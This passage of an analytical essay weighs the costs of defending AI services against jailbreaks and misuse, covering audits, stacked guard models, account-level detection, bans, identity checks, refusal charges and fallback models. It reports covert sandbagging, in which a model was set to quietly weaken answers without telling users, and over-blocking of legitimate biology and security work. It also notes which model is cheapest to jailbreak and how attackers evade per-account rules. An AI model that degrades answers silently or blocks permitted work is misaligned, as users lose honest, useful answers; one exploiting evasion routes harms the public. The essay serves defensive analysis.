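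Both ratios also leave out what each side gains. An attack makes financial sense if a successful use is worth more to the attacker than it costs. A safeguard that raises the cost from 6 cents to $140 might ruin a business that sells spam or simple malware. A criminal group that expects a $1 million ransom would readily pay $14,000, and a group that wants to build a weapon may not care about the price.

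A defender weighs the cost of screening against the harm it prevents. If an attack would cause $100 million of damage, spending $1.02 million a year on screening is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1.02 percentage points. But most of that damage may fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little.

Jailbreaks that cost the same can also differ greatly in the harm they allow. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating system that covers how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Under such a system, a $58 method that yields textbook chemistry could rate lower than a $14,000 method that yields a working attack on a power grid.

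If several companies' models are capable enough for the task, an attacker can also choose the one that is cheapest to break by random search, which in FAR.AI's tests was Grok, at $58. Anthropic and OpenAI may have made their models more than 200 times as expensive to break this way, but an attacker can avoid that cost unless the task requires something Grok can't do.

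## Which defences change the balance of costs?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Its goal was to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could find and stop them before anyone used them at scale. In the formula for cost per use, S/m + q, this means raising the search cost S and lowering m, the number of uses before the provider blocks the method. A better classifier raises S. The measures below mostly affect m and q, and several also make it harder to waste a provider's money.

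### Random audits of passed traffic

Requests that the first stage of a safety cascade clears normally get no further checks. An operator can change this by sending a small random sample of them to the expensive classifier. An attacker can't avoid this audit by fooling the first stage, because the selection doesn't depend on what a request contains.

Let r be the share that the operator audits, d the share of a method's uses that the expensive classifier would recognise, and m the number of uses so far. Then:

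chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − r × d)^m

The table uses an audit of 1%.

| Uses of the method | Classifier recognises every use | Classifier recognises half | Classifier recognises one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 14% |

An audit works best against methods that many people share. It does almost nothing against someone who needs a single answer, because it usually runs after the user has received that answer and can't take it back.

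Auditing a small share of cleared requests costs the provider little. In Anthropic's probe cascade, which clears 94.5% of traffic, auditing 1% of cleared requests would add about 17% to the cost of screening. That is under 0.2% of the cost of the answers, or roughly $170,000 a year for the service with 10 million requests a day in the previous section. Attackers can't raise this cost much, because only 1% of their cleared requests are audited. Since no user is waiting for the result, the provider can run audits when the second stage has spare capacity.

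False alarms are a bigger problem. That service would audit about 94,500 requests a day. If the expensive classifier flags 1% of harmless requests, it produces about 945 false alarms a day, while an attack method used 100 times a day adds one real case. A person or another model then has to separate the real cases from the false alarms.

The audit also fails if the second stage can't detect the attack. The last two columns of the table overstate the chance of detection because they treat each use as an independent chance to catch the method. A classifier that can't recognise a method will probably miss it every time, in which case 10,000 uses are no more likely to expose it than one. A more expensive classifier isn't always better at this. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Reflection AI's model, language models that read the whole session flagged fewer of them than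 the cheap probe did, although the two tests weren't quite alike. On isolated harmful requests, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. An operator who audits long agent sessions may therefore need a different second stage from one who audits single questions.

After an audit detects a jailbreak, attackers can keep using it until it is fixed. Suppose an attacker uses a $14,000 jailbreak ten times an hour. Auditing 1% of traffic would detect it after 100 uses on average, or ten hours. If the fix takes another two days, the attacker gets 480 more uses, and the cost per use falls from about $140 to $24. Auditing 10% of traffic would detect the jailbreak after an hour on average, but would raise the cost per use only to about $29.

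An operator that keeps old traffic can search it for other uses of a newly found attack method, which shortens the rest of the work. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or higher capability to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. This rule burdens customers with confidential data. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent testers withheld their test questions from Fable 5 because of it.

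### Several different screens

An operator can also run several screens on each request and block it if any of them flags it. Luo and Han (2026) tested such combinations in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, using 19 attacks and 15 defences. Despite the paper's title, these combinations are not cascades in the sense used here, because no screen escalates requests to another.

The table shows some of Luo and Han's results for guards that read the prompt. The third column gives the relative cut in attack success, so if attacks achieved 90% of their harmful goals on the unguarded model, a cut of 80% leaves 18%. It averages five attacks on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which they chose because attacks on them often succeed. An attack could make between 5 and 80 attempts at each goal, depending on its type. The last column gives the change in how often a judging model preferred the guarded model's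 answers to a reference model's on ordinary tasks. Those figures come from three other models.

| Guards | Total weights | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86 million | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Medium | 7 billion | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Large | 20 billion | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Small and medium | 7.1 billion | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Small and large | 20.1 billion | 82.3% | −7.0% |
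| All three | 27.1 billion | 94.2% | −9.9% |

Adding the small guard to the medium one cut successful attacks by a third, from 20% to 13% of the original level, for about 1% more weights and no further loss of usefulness. The small guard alone left 46%, so the pair would have left only about 9% if their errors were independent. That estimate is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and many attempts, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that safeguards share some of their errors.

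Adding guards that also read the answer brought the cut to 94.6% in one combination and 97.4% in another. In a test with a small model on one chip, the first combination delayed answers by about half a second and the second by 2.2 seconds. The small and medium pair caused no measurable delay. Memory is a bigger problem than delay. The combination with the half-second delay has 35 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model in the speed test.

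On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the recommended combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100%. They also made the models worse for honest users, in ways that are hard to compare. The larger combinations wrongly rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, while the small and medium pair rejected 1.2%. But on ordinary tasks, the pair reduced usefulness by 6% and 10% on the two models, more than either of the larger combinations.

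Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded on unguarded models and did not adapt them to the guards. Someone searching for a jailbreak would test each attempt against the whole set, so these percentages probably overstate the protection.

A safety cascade can use the same idea more cheaply in its first stage, as OpenAI's parallel filters do. If two cheap screens each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. In the worst case the escalation rate doubles, which costs the provider money.

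### Judging accounts instead of single requests

An attacker searching for a jailbreak makes many failed attempts, which a defender can use to detect the search. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence of this kind for image classifiers. The attacker changes a picture a little at a time and sends each version to see how the classifier responds. No single picture reveals the attack, but it can be detected because the pictures closely resemble one another.

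The defence stores each account's recent pictures as short lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. For each new picture, it calculates the average distance between that picture's list and the few closest stored lists, and raises an alarm if the average is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary pictures would trigger the alarm 0.1% of the time. After an alarm, the operator closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. They measured the attacker's losses by the number of accounts closed.

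The equivalent for language models is a run of slightly different requests after a refusal, which *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. An operator can also count refusals. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of honest requests, about the rate in Anthropic's trial, and the operator reviews every account with at least three refusals in 100 requests. Someone searching for a jailbreak who is refused half the time will reach three refusals after about six attempts. If refusals fell at random among honest users, only about 20 in a million of them would reach three.

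Wrong refusals fall more heavily on users whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If half of all wrong refusals fall on the 1% of users whose work looks most like misuse, 2.5% of those users' requests are wrongly refused, and 46% of those users reach the limit. That is about 4,600 people in a million, nearly all of them doing legitimate work such as network security. Similarity checks also wrongly flag some kinds of legitimate use more than others. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which naturally look alike.

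A ban is therefore a harsh response to a few flags. Luo and Han mention a milder option, which is to apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Because there are few such accounts, the provider can afford to send all their requests to the expensive classifier.

History also helps against a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites an espionage campaign, disrupted by Anthropic, in which the attackers divided break-ins into many requests that each seemed plausible alone. But history does not help detect a method that someone finished developing on another system before using it on this one.

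### What a ban costs the attacker

If an account costs A to replace and lasts n attempts, bans add A/n to the price of each attempt. The next table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% success rate per attempt on chemical weapons, a price of 5 cents per attempt and accounts that last 20 attempts. The account prices are invented.

| Price of a replacement account | Full cost per attempt | Average cost per success |
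|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.05 | $3.57 |
| $5 | $0.30 | $21 |
| $100 | $5.05 | $361 |

Even the $5 account costs the attacker far more than the tokens, so a published attack price that leaves out lost accounts, like UK AISI's, can be much too low. Attackers who try to copy a model also send many similar queries, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one defence forced them to create up to 65 accounts to copy a single model.

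Sixty-five accounts is not many for a well-organised attacker. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Much of this access came through resellers, one of which ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

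A network of that size could defeat any rule applied to one account at a time. The first round of FAR.AI's random search took 40,000 requests per model, or two for each account in the network. The provider therefore has to link the accounts. Anthropic did so in one of the campaigns through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, and it caught another campaign that was still running. But these campaigns were easy to notice because they were so big, and the entire first round of FAR.AI's search would be 400 times smaller.

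### Identity checks

Identity checks make a replacement account more expensive, because an attacker needs another person's documents as well as another email address. Anthropic began checking identity in 2026. TechRadar reported in April that Anthropic might ask users for verification when they tried to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Anthropic asks for a physical identity document and may also ask for a live selfie. It doesn't accept photocopies, digital driving licences or student cards.

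An identity check takes honest users' time and some of their privacy, and anyone without a suitable document loses access. It can fail if attackers buy or steal identities, or pay people to open accounts. It also does little against someone who takes over an account that has already passed.

Knowing who a user is can also reduce false alarms. A question about breaking into a network is less likely to be malicious when it comes from a verified security firm than from a day-old account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company considers "a range of account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards. Security professionals and life science organisations can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions. A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider still has to monitor its use.

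### Making the sender pay

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. They slow down searches and floods, and they complement the spending limits for agents described earlier, but they inconvenience heavy legitimate users. An attacker with thousands of accounts gets thousands of allowances, and if a limit applies to the whole service, the attacker can use up everybody's share.

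A refundable deposit would work like a more expensive account. The provider would return the money to users who follow the rules and keep it when it bans someone. In theory this costs honest users almost nothing, but it makes wrong bans worse. If the 4,600 people in the earlier example each lost a $100 deposit, the loss would fall mainly on security professionals and others in similar work.

Proof of work, which Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 against junk mail, makes the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every message. This is no trouble for someone who sends ten messages a day but takes a lot of computation for someone who sends ten million. In a common version, the server sends a random challenge, and the sender looks for a number that, scrambled together with the challenge, gives a result starting with d zero bits. There is no shortcut, so this takes about 2^d attempts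 on average, or about a million when d is 20. Each extra bit doubles the sender's work, while the server needs only one calculation to check the answer.

In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued that computational puzzles wouldn't stop spam. Spammers sent their mail from other people's hijacked computers and so didn't pay for the computation, and a puzzle hard enough to hold them back would also block many legitimate senders. Faster hardware also weakens puzzles. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, assume that an attacker with graphics chips can calculate a thousand times as fast as one with ordinary processors, so a puzzle that delays an ordinary computer by one second would delay that attacker by a millisecond.

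Computational puzzles have returned as a defence against automated traffic. Since 2023, Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, has let sites on its network require visitors' computers to solve puzzles during an attack. In 2025, many websites tried to slow down bots that collect text for AI training by installing Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before a page loads. Singh and colleagues designed a system for small connected devices that makes the puzzle easier for clients with a good record and doubles the waiting time after each failed solution.

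On an AI service, proof of work costs an attacker far less than the attack costs the service. Suppose a public chatbot requires ten seconds of computation before each session, and an attacker starts 10,000 sessions a day that each waste 10 cents. The puzzles take about 28 hours of processor time. At an assumed 5 cents an hour, the attacker pays $1.39 to waste $1,000, and every honest visitor waits ten seconds. A paid service already charges far more than this through its token prices, so proof of work is useful mainly on free services, to slow down simple scripts.

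### Why one valuable request gets through

A charge stops a request only if it exceeds what the request is worth to the sender after other costs. If a provider adds 1 cent to the price of every request, a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each one will give up, but a criminal who expects $10,000 from one working answer will not. Deterring the criminal would take a charge close to $10,000, which no honest user would pay to ask about a contract. Singh and colleagues exclude one-shot attacks and governments with unlimited budgets from the scope of their system.

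A charge per request affects attackers more while they search for a working method than when they use one they have already found. At a success rate of 1.4%, an attacker pays the charge about 71 times for each success, while an honest user usually pays it once per answer. The difference is even greater if the provider charges only for refusals.

Anthropic tightened its rules on blocked requests during 2026. When Fable 5 launched in June, a request that the classifiers blocked before any output cost the customer nothing (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). According to Anthropic's documentation from that time, it didn't count against rate limits either. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, every refusal counts against the limits. The company also charges for refusals that come before any output in three categories: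 biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

The charges are small. A blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens costs 0.8 cents on Fable 5.2, so 1,000 blocked prompts cost $8. Early refusals in cybersecurity are still free. Anthropic chose the three categories in which it charges because its classifiers raise few false alarms there, and a charge on cybersecurity refusals would fall more often on people doing legitimate work. A provider with more accurate classifiers can therefore charge for refusals more widely.

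### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A refusal gives a wrongly flagged user nothing, so since June 2026 Anthropic has offered many of these users an answer from a weaker Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the switch covers cybersecurity, biology and some requests about developing frontier models. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of switching models. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use its programming interface have to turn it on.

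Sending suspect requests to a weaker model limits the damage from hostile ones only to the extent that the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill. The studies of routers described earlier found that steering harmful requests to a weaker model could make jailbreaks more successful. A provider that does this on purpose accepts that risk because a successful jailbreak of the weaker model should be worth less to an attacker. That is true of tasks such as finding flaws that only the strongest models can find, but not of writing simple malware, which both models can do, so Opus has its own classifiers.

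A fallback answer costs more to produce than a refusal, and the customer normally pays for it at the weaker model's price. Switching models during a long conversation adds to the cost because the new model has to process the whole conversation again. Storing that input for reuse normally costs 1.25 to 2 times the ordinary input price. At launch, Anthropic charged a tenth of the ordinary price when a conversation moved to a new model, so moving 100,000 tokens cost as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens. Anthropic still gives a credit for most such switches.

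When developers have the automatic switch on, later requests in the same conversation go directly to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves the cost of an attempt on Fable that would probably end in another refusal. But the weaker model, like any second stage, has limited capacity. If it is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the user gets the refusal, so a flood of flagged requests can leave honest users without the fallback.

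An attacker might also trigger the fallback for another user by planting text in web pages or files, because the classifiers check everything the model reads. This could lower the quality of that user's work, even though the attacker gets no harmful answer.

### What legitimate users lost

The softer response made it easier for Anthropic to block broadly. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions going to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months while the company refined its classifier. Users in other fields got Fable 5 sooner, while biologists mostly had to use the weaker model for their work. Fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects involved a fallback, but that average doesn't reflect the experience of someone who works on viruses.

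In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly stay with Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still go to Opus, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Security firms that test their clients' defences can't use Fable for much of that work, because the same steps would work in a real break-in. The later Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic, but its classifiers still triggered more often than Opus 5's.

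Anthropic tells users when a switch happens, so an attacker also learns that an attempt has failed. A hidden switch would make the attacker's search harder, as the random delay before a ban does in Chen and colleagues' system. Anthropic tried something similar at Fable 5's launch. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document described how Fable would quietly weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Researchers and developers objected within hours, because a user could get a poor answer without knowing that the model had held back. Anthropic then made the intervention visible and warned that it would affect a larger number of harmless requests.
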